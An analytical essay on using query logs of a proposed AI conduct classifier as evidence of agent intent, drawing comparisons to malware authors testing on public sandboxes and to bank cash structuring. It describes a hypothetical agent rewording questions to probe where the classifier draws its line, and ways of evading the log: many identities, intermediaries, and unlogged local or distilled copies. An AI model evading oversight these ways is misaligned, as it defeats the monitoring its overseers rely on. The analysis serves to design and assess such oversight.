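# Query logs as evidence when AI agents can ask through many identities, go-betweens or local copies

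## What a query log records and the three ways around it

A query log is a service operator's record of the questions people and programs ask the service, including who asked, when, and what answer they got. Such a log could serve as evidence about AI agents, which are programs that take a general instruction from a person or a company and then plan and act on their own, for example by placing orders, sending messages or moving money. If a public service told agents in advance whether a planned action is permitted, its log would show which agents kept asking about forbidden actions. How much could anyone conclude from that log when an agent with something to hide can ask under several names, get someone else to ask, or use a copy of the service that nobody logs?

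### Institutions that classify conduct

The service comes from a theory of law. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) asked how a community could have a legal order without police or a court able to enforce its judgments. Their model has one seller and two buyers who pay in advance. Occasionally, the seller can deliver poor work and keep the money saved. A cheated buyer can only stop buying for a while, and one buyer's boycott is too small a loss to deter the seller.

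Some numbers make the problem concrete. Suppose the price is 100, a proper delivery costs 55, and the seller values a sale next period at 90% of a sale today. Cheating saves 55. Losing one buyer for a period costs 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so cheating pays. Losing both costs 81, and it stops paying. (In general the cost c has to lie between δP/(1+δ) and 2δP/(1+2δ), where P is the price and δ the discount factor, here 0.9.)

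So the buyers have to boycott together, and over the same things. That is difficult because each buyer has a private sense of what counts as a bad delivery, which the other can't reproduce. They need a third party that reasons about whether conduct is wrongful, reaches stable verdicts, and can be freely consulted by everyone, including the seller. If those verdicts agree often enough with each buyer's own sense of being wronged, a buyer has a reason to boycott even over a wrong done to the other. If she didn't join the boycott, the other players would infer that she no longer backs the arrangement, and the threat that keeps the seller honest would be gone.

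Hadfield and Weingast call this reference a "common logic". The later term is "classification institution", which means a body that tells a community, through published judgments, which conduct counts as punishable. Supreme courts, village elders and merchant guilds are examples.

In the model, consultation is free for everybody, including anyone who means to cheat. Nothing in the model depends on who consulted the institution or how often, so a query log is an addition to the theory. It may be an awkward one, because people have a reason not to ask questions if an operator treats them as suspicious, and a community whose members do not ask will coordinate less well.

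### The proposal for AI agents

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) apply the idea to software in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*. They start from the fact that no instruction covers every situation. A retailer may tell its purchasing agent to choose suppliers by price, quality and reputation, and the agent will still encounter a court judgment, a bribe or a politician's request that the instruction didn't cover. A human buyer in that position can ask a colleague or a lawyer.

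They propose Model Specification Institutions for agents. A trade association or a state would bring together citizens, experts or jurors, chosen under fixed rules, to deliberate and write a document that sets out what agents may do. The institution would use the document to produce worked examples and a reward model, which is a program that scores an agent's behaviour during training. It would also run, or help others to run, a real-time interface that agents could query in the middle of a task. A hard question might go to a human jury, or to a model that predicts what such a jury would decide and is regularly checked against cases that real juries have heard. This kind of predictive model is a conduct classifier, which takes a description of a planned action and labels the action permitted or forbidden.

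All of this is a proposal. No Model Specification Institution appears to be answering agents' questions in late 2026, and two papers from this year support that reading. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) reviewed the existing tools for identifying and controlling agents and found none that assigns legal responsibility for agents' actions across organisations and in real time. They are promoting their own architecture, which gives them a reason to judge the alternatives harshly, but others see the same gap. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that agents can now do much of what people do on the web, but that the accepted laws, norms and practices for letting them do it are still missing.

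Companies do run private versions. Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, sells a service that intercepts the requests an agent sends to its tools through a gateway, checks each against rules the customer has written, allows or refuses it, and logs the decision, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. The service became generally available on 3 March, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The chip maker NVIDIA offers OpenShell, which confines an agent to a sealed environment and checks every connection it opens. In both cases the company that deploys the agent writes the rules, so they bind nobody else. The rules can also let through actions they should block. Blycha and colleagues note that under OpenShell, an order placed with an approved supplier uses the same permitted connection whether it is above or below the agent's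 spending limit.

Companies that sell access to language models already use the other half of the idea, drawing conclusions from who keeps asking. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how the company sorts requests to its GPT-5 models by risk. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high levels gets an error and a warning email, and it loses access if the requests continue past a set time, usually seven days. The parallel is only partial, because OpenAI is looking for attempts to get hazardous information, whereas a conduct classifier would receive questions about what the rules allow.

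### One question, from agent to log

Hadfield and colleagues describe a large retailer with an agent that deals with its suppliers, perhaps thousands of them. A local elected official writes to urge the retailer to drop a supplier that opposed his re-election. Suppose the retailers' association runs a conduct classifier, and its members have agreed that their agents will not give in to political pressure when choosing suppliers.

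The agent first has to turn its situation into a question. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a sample rule that specifies who is acting, the action, what the action applies to, and a condition. The rule lets a user called John process refunds if the amount is below $500. The purchasing agent's question has the same parts. The agent is acting for this retailer, which is its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. It wants to end a contract with this supplier because an official has asked for it. The classifier returns a result that the action is forbidden, and the operator's log gains an entry.

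A few minutes of such a log might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Time | Identity | Planned action, as the agent describes it | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14 | Agent 7, retailer R | End the contract with supplier S, which delivered late on six of its last ten orders | Permitted |
| 09:15 | Agent 7, retailer R | End the contract with supplier T because an official wants it, T having opposed his re-election | Forbidden |
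| 09:17 | Agent 7, retailer R | Let T's contract lapse, as the official wishes | Forbidden |
| 09:18 | Agent 7, retailer R | Meet the official's wish and give T's prices as the reason | Forbidden |

The questions at 09:14 and 09:15 are the kind the classifier is meant to answer. By 09:17 the agent has changed the description but not the purpose. The last two entries look like probes, queries sent to learn where the classifier's boundary lies rather than to settle a real choice. An operator who finds the pattern suspicious can flag the agent.

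This record doesn't show what the agent did at 09:19. The agent may well have kept supplier T. The descriptions are the agent's own and could be false, and the recorded identity is whatever the operator was willing to accept.

The private systems also show how advice differs from enforcement. AWS lets customers run their rules in a mode that records each decision without enforcing it, or in one that also blocks what the rules forbid. In both modes the agent's actual requests go through the gateway, so the log records what the agent tried to do. Those requests don't pass through a public classifier that only gives advice. Its log contains only the questions agents ask it, so it misses anything an agent does without asking first.

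### Why repeated questions might show intent

An agent that wants to keep to the rules needs no more answers after the first "forbidden". It can drop the plan or take the matter back to its principal. One that wants the outcome even if it is forbidden has a use for more questions, because it learns a little more from each answer about which descriptions pass. Hadfield and colleagues distinguish normative competence, the ability to foresee and avoid sanctions, from normative compliance, which means keeping to the community's classifications even where no one would punish a breach. An agent that is competent but not compliant will find a conduct classifier at least as useful as an honest agent does.

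But honest agents also ask near the line, and careful ones do it most, because that is where they are unsure. They don't need a classifier to judge an ordinary purchase or an outright bribe. A newcomer may also have to ask many questions to learn whom to believe. *Normative Modules* (2024) describes experiments on language-model agents with a component that queries classification institutions and learns which of them the community obeys. In one experiment, the only institution available had no authority, and the agent with the component learned to ignore it as more of the other agents did. Such queries are probes by the definition above, but they are not malicious.

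Evidence from deployed systems supports this. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the company's safeguards will occasionally flag legitimate security research because it is still calibrating them. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* advises users whose allowed request did not get through to try again with a narrower scope and less context. A user who follows this advice leaves a refused request in the log, immediately followed by a reworded one. That pattern is hard to distinguish from what agent 7 did between 09:15 and 09:18.

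The two kinds of agent might differ in why they reword their questions. An honest agent that isn't allowed to drop T on political grounds moves on to other business, or asks about T's late deliveries because T does deliver late. But anyone reading the log has to guess the purpose from the words. There seem to be no measurements of how honest and ill-intentioned agents differ in what they ask a conduct classifier, which is unsurprising while no such classifier is public. The idea that repeated questions are a sign of intent is still only a reasonable hypothesis.

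### Three ways around the log

An agent, or the person behind it, may know about the log and try to get around it. One way is to spread the questions over many identities. The last three entries in the table would then appear under three names, and each would look like an ordinary question. The log would still contain all three, but the operator would need linking, which means finding that queries from different identities come from one source, to see that they are connected. This method depends largely on how easy it is to get a new identity. For products that people can try without signing in, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests using a session number in place of a user name, and users can easily start a new session. OpenAI also reminds its business customers that blocking a user achieves little if the user can open another account. An agent can also start sub-agents to do parts of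 its task, and each might ask under its own name, which is one reason for the various schemes to register agents.

Another way is to ask through an intermediary, a person, company or service that sends a query on behalf of someone the operator does not see. Most intermediaries have ordinary business reasons to exist. Vercel, a web-hosting company, passes its customers' requests on to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others. Its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains that Vercel will attach a code that stands for the individual end user, without revealing who that is, if the customer supplies one. OpenAI recommends such codes but does not require them, and it warns that without them a whole organisation may lose access over what one of its users did. The log therefore records the question under the intermediary's name. The agent that wanted to know has no flag against it, while the intermediary,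 whose traffic mixes the questions of many clients, can be flagged through no fault of its own. Pattison and colleagues want agents to declare their purpose and their principal, which would help with honest agents behind an intermediary but do little about one that lies.

The third way is to run a local copy of the classifier on a machine where the operator keeps no log, so that no question reaches the operator under any name. The copy could be an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published so that anyone can run it, as developers already do with some safety classifiers. It could also come from distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's answers. A copy's answers are less reliable, because it may imitate the original poorly or miss recent changes in the rules. The proposal for Model Specification Institutions makes this route easier. Hadfield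 and colleagues want the institutions to produce authoritative examples and reward models for developers to train on, which would give someone much of what they need to build a private classifier. Providing these materials follows from the institutions' purpose, which is to make the rules known. A classifier that nobody could copy would give a better log, but developers would have less to train their agents on.

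### How much a flag is worth

The likelihood ratio lets us compare cases as different as malware, bank deposits and web certificates. It depends on three quantities: d, the chance that the operator flags an ill-intentioned agent that asks openly; e, the share of ill-intentioned agents that bypass the log; and f, the share of honest agents that the operator flags by mistake.

The weight of a flag is the number of times likelier a flag is for an ill-intentioned agent than for an honest one:

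weight of a flag = (1 − e)d / f

A clean record has a ratio of its own, the chance of having no flag if ill-intentioned over the chance of having no flag if honest:

ratio of a clean record = [1 − (1 − e)d] / (1 − f)

Multiplying the prior odds of bad intent by the ratio gives the updated odds. A ratio above 1 therefore raises the odds, one below 1 lowers them, and one close to 1 barely changes them.

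Suppose d = 0.6, f = 0.001, and one agent in every 1,000 is ill-intentioned. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Among a million agents, 1,000 are then ill-intentioned and 999,000 are honest. If everyone asks openly (e = 0), the operator flags 600 ill-intentioned agents and 999 honest ones. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.001 = 600, and it raises the chance that an agent is ill-intentioned from 0.1% to a little over 37%. Most flagged agents are still honest, so a flag is a good reason to look more closely but not to punish. A clean record has a ratio of 0.40, which lowers the chance of bad intent from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,500.

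If 90% of the ill-intentioned agents go around the log while the honest ones carry on as before, the operator flags 60 ill-intentioned agents and the same 999 honest ones. The weight of a flag drops to 60, and the probability that a flagged agent is ill-intentioned drops to about 6%. A clean record is even weaker evidence. Its ratio is 0.94, so an agent without a flag is almost as suspect as one the operator knows nothing about.

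That calculation assumes that only ill-intentioned agents leave. Honest agents may leave too, for instance because their principals do not want an outside operator to read their sourcing plans. If a share h of honest agents leaves, flags fall on only (1 − h)f of them, and the weight of a flag becomes (1 − e)d / [(1 − h)f]. If h equals e, this reduces to d/f, which is 600 again. The log is then a tenth of its original size, with 60 guilty and about 100 innocent agents flagged, and each flag has the same weight as at the start. But coverage, the share of ill-intentioned agents whose questions reach the log at all, is still 10%, the same as when a flag weighed 60.

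| | Weight of a flag | Chance of bad intent after a flag | Ratio of a clean record | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone asks openly | 600 | 37% | 0.40 | 100% |
| 90% of ill-intentioned agents go around the log | 60 | 6% | 0.94 | 10% |
| 90% of all agents go around the log | 600 | 37% | 0.94 | 10% |

The weight of a flag matters when judging a particular flagged agent, coverage matters when estimating how much misconduct the log will ever reveal, and the clean record matters when deciding whether to clear an agent. How much a clean record counts for depends on what "clean" includes. The ratio of 0.94 in the last row applies to any agent without a flag, and most of those never asked anything. For an agent known to have put all its questions to the classifier openly without drawing a flag, the ratio is again 0.40. An operator who treats an empty record as a record of innocent questions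 will therefore trust the agent more than the evidence justifies.

The example also assumes that evaders' questions never reach the log, which is true of local copies. When an agent uses many identities, its questions do reach the log, so coverage in the strict sense stays high, but d, the chance that the pattern leads to a flag, falls. This difference doesn't affect the weight, because only the product (1 − e)d enters the formula. It matters a great deal for the remedy, because better linking of identities can raise d again but can't recover questions that were never sent.

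Of the illustrative values, f = 0.001 is probably the most generous. For comparison, *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) gave a small language model, GPT-4o mini, the text of the European data-protection regulation and had it judge transcripts of agents at work. The model reported a violation in 4% of the ordinary support requests that contained none. If f is 0.04, a flag has a weight of 15 even if everyone asks openly, and the chance of bad intent after a flag is 1.5%.

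The comparison is rough because the 4% is a rate per dialogue and f is a rate per agent. If a single mark were enough for a flag and errors were independent, 87% of honest agents would be flagged after 50 dialogues. An operator who waits for a pattern, or has a better model, could do far better than 4%. Even with f near 4%, though, a flag soon loses its value as evidence as evasion rises. At e = 0.9 its weight is 1.5. Past e = 0.93 the weight falls below 1, and a flag becomes weak evidence that the agent is honest, because nearly all the ill-intentioned are then evading detection and most of the clumsy questions come from people who saw no reason to hide.

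The operator cannot work out e from the log. The expected number of guilty agents flagged is 60 whether there are 1,000 ill-intentioned agents of whom 90% stay away or 100 who all ask openly. Evidence about e has to come from outside the log, for example from a seized server or from an offender caught by other means, whose questions an investigator can then look for.

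## Malware authors who tested their work on a public sandbox

Security researchers have already searched the query log of a malware sandbox for malware authors among its users. A malware sandbox is a sealed-off computer that runs a suspicious program and reports what the program does, such as which files it opens and which machines it contacts. Several sandboxes are free public websites. Most people who upload a file want to know whether something they have received is dangerous. Malware authors can use the same report to test a new program, because one that raises no alarm in the sandbox is more likely to go undetected on a victim's computer.

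In *Needles in a Haystack* (2015), Graziano, Canali and colleagues give further reasons for submitting unfinished work. An author may want to learn how the sandbox behaves, so that the finished program can detect it and appear harmless there, or may try to break out of it. Someone who edits a program after each report and resubmits it is doing much the same as agent 7 did when it reworded its questions. But agent 7 only described its plan, and could have described it falsely. A sandbox runs the program itself, so an author who wants a useful result has to submit the real program.

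### From 32 million submissions to 3,038 flags

The researchers had the records of Anubis, a popular public sandbox, from 2006 to 2013. They wanted files that an individual had uploaded by hand and that nobody had seen in circulation before. To find them, they discarded everything else in steps:

| What remained | Number |
|---|---|
| All submissions | 32,294,094 |
| From ordinary users, not bulk submitters such as security companies | 6,660,022 |
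| Not already part of a bulk submission | 522,699 |
| New to Symantec, a security company | 420,750 |
| New to VirusTotal, a site that checks files with dozens of antivirus programs | 214,321 |
| Intact programs of the right type | 184,548 |
| Not packed | 121,856 |

(A packed program is compressed or encrypted, so its code becomes readable only when it runs.) The final 121,856 files came from 68,250 IP addresses.

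A new file is poor evidence that its author sent it, because some malware changes its own form as it spreads, which makes every copy look new. So the researchers looked for a series of versions that showed the author's edits. They used ssdeep, a tool that scores the similarity of two files' contents from 0 to 100, and grouped files that scored above 70 and arrived within the same seven days. Then they moved the seven-day window forward by a day and compared again. If file A resembled B in one window and B resembled C in the next, they put all three in one cluster, so a cluster could cover several months of work. This produced 5,972 clusters with an average of 4.5 files each, or about 27,000 files in total. They dropped the other 95,000 or so, which weren't similar enough to any other file.

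The researchers made almost no use of submitters' identities to group the files. They recorded when two files came from the same IP or email address, and these links would have connected another 10,811 files to the clusters. But they considered such links weak, because they are more likely to be wrong than links based on similar content, and left them out of their automatic analysis.

To separate clusters that showed an author developing a program from those that did not, the researchers then computed 48 features for each cluster. The most useful features included the time between building a program and submitting it, the number of functions that changed between versions, and whether the running program connected back to its submitter's network. An expert examined 157 randomly chosen clusters by hand and judged 66 to be development and 91 not. The researchers used these labeled clusters to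 train a logistic model tree, which is a decision tree with a regression formula at the end of each branch.

In ten-fold cross-validation, which tests the model on each tenth of the examples after training it on the rest, it found 97.4% of the development clusters and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the others. With a single split, 70% for training and 30% for testing, it found all the development clusters but wrongly flagged 11.1% of the others. The second error rate is less alarming than it looks, because such a test would contain about 27 innocent clusters, and 11.1% of 27 is three. But the error rates do rest on few examples.

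The model flagged 3,038 clusters, about half the total. By the cross-validated rates, a development cluster was about 26 times as likely to be flagged as any other cluster (0.974/0.037). If only one cluster in 1,000 had been development, a flag would have raised the chance to less than 3%. But the chance was already near one half before the model ran, because the filters and the clustering had removed almost everything else. At the same rates, roughly 110 of the 3,038 flags would be mistakes, or roughly 370 with the 11.1% error rate. The researchers checked 20 flagged clusters and found no mistakes, which is compatible with either number.

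A correct flag means that the file's author probably submitted it, not necessarily that the author meant harm. Antivirus programs recognised malware in 1,474 of the flagged clusters, 1,082 of which were trojans (malware that poses as something harmless). Many of the rest contained small probes that only collected information about the sandbox. Symantec's software later detected 228 of the files on its customers' computers, on average 135 days after they were submitted to Anubis. The flags averaged fewer than two a day over six years, and an operator who read them as they arose would have had months of warning.

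### What likeness of content can link

In one of the flagged clusters, the content of the files linked two IP addresses and pointed towards a person. Somebody submitted four versions of a program from one address during one night. A fifth file, written in a different programming language, came from the other address the next day. ssdeep still scored the fourth and fifth files as a perfect match, because the fifth contained the whole of the fourth. None of the antivirus programs on VirusTotal recognised the first four files as malicious, but 37 out of 50 recognised the fifth. The program also looked up an internet address that turned out to belong to the machine used to submit it.

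This is good news for an operator who fears that an agent will spread its questions over several names, because an author who wants to know whether version four passes must submit something very close to it, whatever name they use. But we can't tell from one cluster how often the method works against people who try to defeat it. Later studies of VirusTotal give a better idea, because VirusTotal attaches a code to each submitter, derived from their account or, if they have none, their IP address.

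Huang, Zheng and colleagues processed 153 million submissions over 102 days for *Android Malware Development on Public Malware Scanning Platforms* (2016). They picked out submitter codes with suspicious records, analysed the files submitted under them, and found 1,623 codes that seemed to belong to Android malware developers. Of these, 234 (14%) fell into 78 groups of codes that had submitted similar files.

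Yuan, Hu and colleagues objected in *Towards Large-Scale Hunting for Android Negative-Day Malware* (2019) that this search begins with single identities, so a developer can escape it by using several. Their program ignored the submitter code and grouped files by properties that malware authors seldom disguise, such as the number of components in an app and the permissions it requests. It looked for groups that contained both recognised malware and files that no antivirus program had yet flagged. In the records for January 2016 it found ten such groups, nine of which came from more than one identity, including one from 25. In the records for May 2018, 12 of the 15 groups came from more than one identity, and the most for any group was 41.

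The gap between 14% and 90% probably comes largely from where each search began. A developer who submits one file per identity leaves no suspicious record under any of them, so Huang and colleagues would have missed the people who hid best. Having several identities doesn't prove an intention to hide either, since a user without an account gets a new code with each new IP address. But some groups did open many accounts. Engadget's *Hackers are using Google's antivirus tool to test their attacks* (2014) reports that the researcher Brandon Dixon found several hacking teams on VirusTotal, including two with links to state operations. Softpedia's *Using info from the service, threat actors can be identified, researcher finds* reports that one group he followed went from a single account to more than 15 within a few months.

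Linking by content also produces false links, as well as correct links that are misleading. Two of the 15 groups from 2018 were false alarms. Their 54 apps looked alike because ordinary people had made them from the same templates in Appbyme, an online kit for non-programmers. In the study by Huang and colleagues, 13 accounts correctly linked to one "malware writer" turned out to belong to a penetration tester, someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses. He was testing whether antivirus programs could be fooled, and he published his results at a security conference.

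Both problems would probably be worse for a conduct classifier. Many honest agents will run on the same model and from similar templates, so they will ask about late deliveries in nearly the same words. There is also much less to compare, because a question to the classifier may have only an actor, an action, an object and a condition, whereas the four versions in the overnight cluster shared on average 169 of 172 functions. Similar wording would therefore be a poor way to link questions. Rare details, such as supplier T and the official who wants it gone, would be better. An agent can easily reword a question, but if it changes the details that matter, the answer no longer applies to its plan.

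The method has gaps even for malware. Graziano and colleagues left out packed files because they needed readable code to check their results by hand. This removed about 63,000 candidates, a third of those remaining at that stage. Most of their features would have worked on packed files too, though nobody knows how well. A more basic problem is that two versions look unrelated if the author changes so much between them that the score falls below 70. Yuan and colleagues add that obfuscation, which disguises a program's code without changing what it does, can distort ssdeep scores, and that file names, one of the most useful features in the Anubis study, are easy to change.

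A shared address was too unreliable to raise suspicion on its own, but it was valuable once the content of the files had given an analyst a reason to look. One cluster contained two dull-looking files, submitted from the same French address within 23 hours. Links by address led to six more files from the same week that were too different for ssdeep to connect. All six were probes or tests of ways to detect a sandbox. None of these studies can count the authors whose disguise worked, so the 97.4% detection rate applies only to series of files similar enough to form a cluster.

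### Early submissions that went unread

Graziano and colleagues also searched the whole Anubis archive, without any filters, for files from twelve well-known campaigns of targeted attacks. They had 1,271 file fingerprints to look for. In every campaign, at least one file had reached Anubis before the public learned of the attack:

| Campaign | Months before public disclosure | Submitted from |
|---|---|---|
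| Operation Aurora | 4 | US |
| Red October | 8 | Romania |
| APT1 | 43 | US |
| Stuxnet | 1 | US |
| Beebus | 22 | Germany |
| LuckyCat | 3 | US |
| BrutePOS | 5 | France |
| NetTraveler | 14 | US |
| Pacific PlugX | 12 | US |
| Pitty Tiger | 42 | US |
| Regin | 44 | UK |
| Equation | 23 | US |

The researchers do not claim that the attackers submitted these files to test their tools. All of the files were already in circulation when they reached the sandbox, and a victim or an analyst may have submitted them after noticing something odd. Several came from large American universities, where a monitoring system may have collected and forwarded them automatically. An early submission is therefore weak evidence about the person who made it. The same would hold for questions to a conduct classifier, since an agent that asks about a corrupt scheme may have received the proposal from somebody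 else, as Agent 7 had when it first asked about supplier T.

The researchers also caution that nobody paid attention to the files until it was too late. Graziano later softened this claim in a post for Cisco, which sells security products. He wrote that security companies usually detect a threat within hours, but that it took months or years to label the files correctly and connect them with the right campaign. Either way, the archive held the evidence for up to 44 months, and it became useful only after investigators had learned from outside the archive which files to look for.

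VirusTotal deals with this partly by sharing what it receives. It passes new files to outside security companies, 71 of them according to *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025), and keeps the results. It may also share the files with paying customers and antivirus partners (VirusTotal, *How it works*). Users can write rules that search the recorded behaviour of submitted files (VirusTotal, *Process trees in Livehunt*, 2026). An author who tests malware there is therefore giving it to the companies that will try to block it. eWeek's *How Do They Make All That Malware?* concluded that a file which passes the test won't stay undetected for long.

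Huang and colleagues traced 13,855 files to developers, and 64% of them got past every antivirus program when first submitted. Analysts checked 890 of these for the researchers, and all were malicious. The researchers also resubmitted 7,789 undetected files for scanning over about three weeks, and by the end antivirus programs had flagged fewer than 500. Antivirus companies had access to the files throughout, but with some 1.5 million submissions a day at the time, the companies may never have looked at these ones.

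Computing power is a smaller obstacle than it was. In *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal*, van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues (2022) grouped 235 million files in 15 hours by matching structural fingerprints instead of comparing files pair by pair. They found 190,000 files that no antivirus program had flagged in clusters made up mostly of known malware. Someone still has to examine these suspect files to confirm whether they are malware.

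Sharing may also deter honest users, such as companies whose files contain confidential data. VirusTotal offers them a separate service that does not pass files to third parties. But VirusTotal's *Private Scanning* states that the service's reports leave out antivirus programs' verdicts, which are what a malware author wants. The operator of a conduct classifier could copy this design and give its authoritative answers only to agents that accept query logging. That works as long as the answers are not available elsewhere. Graziano and colleagues acknowledged that malware authors may react to their study by moving to private checkers, and scanners that promised not to share submissions were already available.

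## Cash deposits split to stay below the reporting limit

American banks report large cash transactions to the government, and people who want to avoid a report sometimes split their cash into deposits that are each too small to trigger one. Unlike a malware author who moves to a private scanner, they keep using the service that holds the records, so every deposit still appears in the bank's books. This is called structuring, and it has been a crime in itself in the US since 1986, even when the money is honestly earned.

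### The report, the daily total and the offence

The duty to report goes back to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. Under the current regulation, eCFR's *§ 1010.311 Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency*, a bank must report each deposit, withdrawal or other transfer of more than $10,000 in cash. The report, called a currency transaction report, names the person who carried out the transaction and the person or business it was for. The bank files it whether or not it suspects wrongdoing, so the report is more like an ordinary entry in a query log than a flag.

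The Treasury set the limit in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. In *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, put the equivalent in 2023 prices at about $72,880. Many ordinary shops and restaurants now have takings close to the limit, though sums that large were much rarer when it was set.

Since 1987 banks have also had to add transactions together. The current rule, eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, treats cash transactions on one business day as a single transaction if the bank knows they are "by or on behalf of any person" and they total more than $10,000. Transactions at all the bank's domestic branches count toward the total. If the bank knows that three employees each deposited $4,000 in cash for the same shop on one day, it has to report $12,000.

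*Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), illustrates suspicious patterns with six transactions. The last two columns of the table below apply the rules to them, assuming that all six are deposits for one person and that the bank knows it.

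| Date | Cash | Report if each deposit counts alone | Report if the day's deposits count together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 January | $10,000 | No | No |
| 5 January | $9,000 | No | No |
| 6 January | $8,000 | No | No |
| 7 January | $7,000 | No | No |
| 10 January | $6,000 and $5,000 | No | Yes, for $11,000 |

The daily total puts $11,000 of the $45,000 in the government's records. For the rest, the government relies on the bank to report its suspicions. GAO explained in an earlier study that a bank must file a suspicious activity report, generally for sums of $5,000 or more, if it thinks a customer is splitting transactions to avoid a report. This second report is the equivalent of a flag, and it can cover deposits made on different days.

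*§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* (govinfo) makes splitting transactions an offence only when it is done "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules. According to FindLaw's copy of the same section, the maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender also breaks another federal law or the splitting is part of a pattern of illegal activity worth more than $100,000 in a year. The government can also take the money.

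In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court considered how much a person must know to be guilty of splitting cash to avoid a report. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000. When he arrived with $100,000 in cash, the casino told him it would have to report the payment, so he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. He knew about the reports and meant to avoid them, but said he hadn't known that splitting was illegal. At the time, the statute punished only people who broke it "willfully", and the Court ruled five to four that the government had to prove he knew he was breaking the law. The majority pointed out that people may split cash for reasons that have little to do with crime, such as fear of burglars or a wish to hide their wealth from a former spouse.

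Congress removed the requirement of wilfulness the same year, so prosecutors no longer have to prove that a defendant knew that splitting transactions was illegal. They still have to prove that the defendant split transactions, knew that banks must report cash above $10,000, and intended to evade that duty. A pattern of deposits proves only the first of these.

### Half a million reports of splitting a year

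Financial institutions filed 20.5 million currency transaction reports in fiscal year 2024, about 56,000 a day, and 4.7 million suspicious activity reports, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, collects both. GAO found that more than 500,000 suspicious activity reports in 2023 concerned transactions split to stay below the reporting limit.

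Investigators open few of the routine reports. Of some 167 million filed in fiscal years 2014–2023, they opened about 5.4% through FinCEN's portal. Some agencies also keep copies on their own systems. In fiscal year 2023, investigators opened less than 3% of the decade's reports through the portal and these copies combined. Opening a report doesn't mean using it, because an officer can download up to 5,000 at once from the portal. But an officer can also read some details in the search results without opening a report.

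Yet an estimated 96% of the agencies with direct access had used the reports in the previous three years, and 47% searched them in every investigation as standard practice. They mostly looked up people they already suspected. The IRS's criminal investigation arm traced only about 35 new cases a year to currency transaction reports. Like the sandbox archive, the reports are most useful to someone who already knows what to look for.

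Investigators told GAO that another reason to keep the routine reports is that criminals change their behaviour to stay below the limit, which makes them easier to catch in other ways, including through reports of structuring. Officers opened structuring reports through the portal more than 450,000 times a year between 2019 and 2022. That is almost the number of new structuring reports in 2023, though more than one officer will have opened some of the reports. The routine reports may therefore be valuable partly because of what people do to avoid them, a benefit the 5.4% doesn't include.

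Keeping deposits just below the reporting limit suggests an intent to avoid it only if the depositor knows the limit. Homeland Security officials told GAO that raising the limit could make it harder to prove that a suspect knew it. An operator of a conduct classifier would face the same trade-off in deciding whether to publish the number of forbidden answers that leads to a flag. If it published the number, agents could stay below it. If it kept the number secret, fewer could do so, but an agent that stopped just short of it would reveal nothing about its intentions.

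Moving the limit also changes who has a reason to split. In September 2026 FinCEN renewed an order that requires some money services businesses near the Mexican border, such as currency exchanges and cheque cashers, to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. The order also encourages them to report customers who seem to be staying below $1,000, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses Along the Southwest* (2026). For banks, by contrast, the administration is moving towards looser reporting rules, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House panel on 15 September (Hill, *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks*, 2026). GAO estimated that a $20,000 limit would have removed 65% of the routine reports in fiscal year 2023, but 76% of law enforcement agencies expected a higher limit to hurt their work.

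The Treasury may also consider how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). A long and uneventful relationship lowers the prior odds of bad intent, so a flag with the same likelihood ratio should justify less suspicion.

### Whose money the IRS seized

The best evidence on what can be inferred about a depositor from splitting comes from TIGTA's audit. The IRS had been using civil forfeiture, which takes property without convicting its owner, against people whose deposits looked structured. In fiscal years 2012–2014, structuring was the main ground for such a seizure in 431 investigations. TIGTA randomly sampled 306 of them, dropped five that didn't fit its criteria, and could establish the source of the money in 278 of the rest.

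In 252 of the 278 cases (91%), TIGTA found no evidence that the money came from crime or had been used for it. The IRS established tax violations in 21 of these cases. In the other 231, the owners forfeited $17.1 million although nobody had shown any offence except the alleged structuring. Most of the 252 cases involved businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations.

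Many of the owners had split their cash on purpose. TIGTA obtained records of 229 interviews, and in 141 of them (62%) the owner knew that transactions above $10,000 required some kind of form and admitted keeping below that amount. The pattern was fairly good evidence of deliberate splitting but much poorer evidence that the owner had another offence to hide. Investigators established another offence in only 47 of the 278 cases (17%), including the tax violations.

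The owners' explanations help account for the difference. Some had insurance policies that limited how much cash they could carry, and some wanted to avoid bank fees or worried about their safety. Others were following advice from a friend or a bank employee, or disliked the paperwork. Another 39 said they wanted to keep their finances from the government. That motive is closer to what the law forbids, but it still doesn't reveal a second crime. In 54 cases, TIGTA judged the explanation realistic enough that IRS procedures required agents to consider it. In 43 of those cases, TIGTA found no evidence that agents had done so.

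The 91% is probably too high an estimate for everyone who splits deposits. TIGTA sampled civil seizures in which structuring was the main ground, so the sample would often leave out a drug dealer whose splitting came to light in a trafficking case. Some of the apparently lawful owners may also have been hiding income. TIGTA thought many of the patterns could indicate tax avoidance, but investigators generally did not refer the cases to the IRS's auditors, who might have found it.

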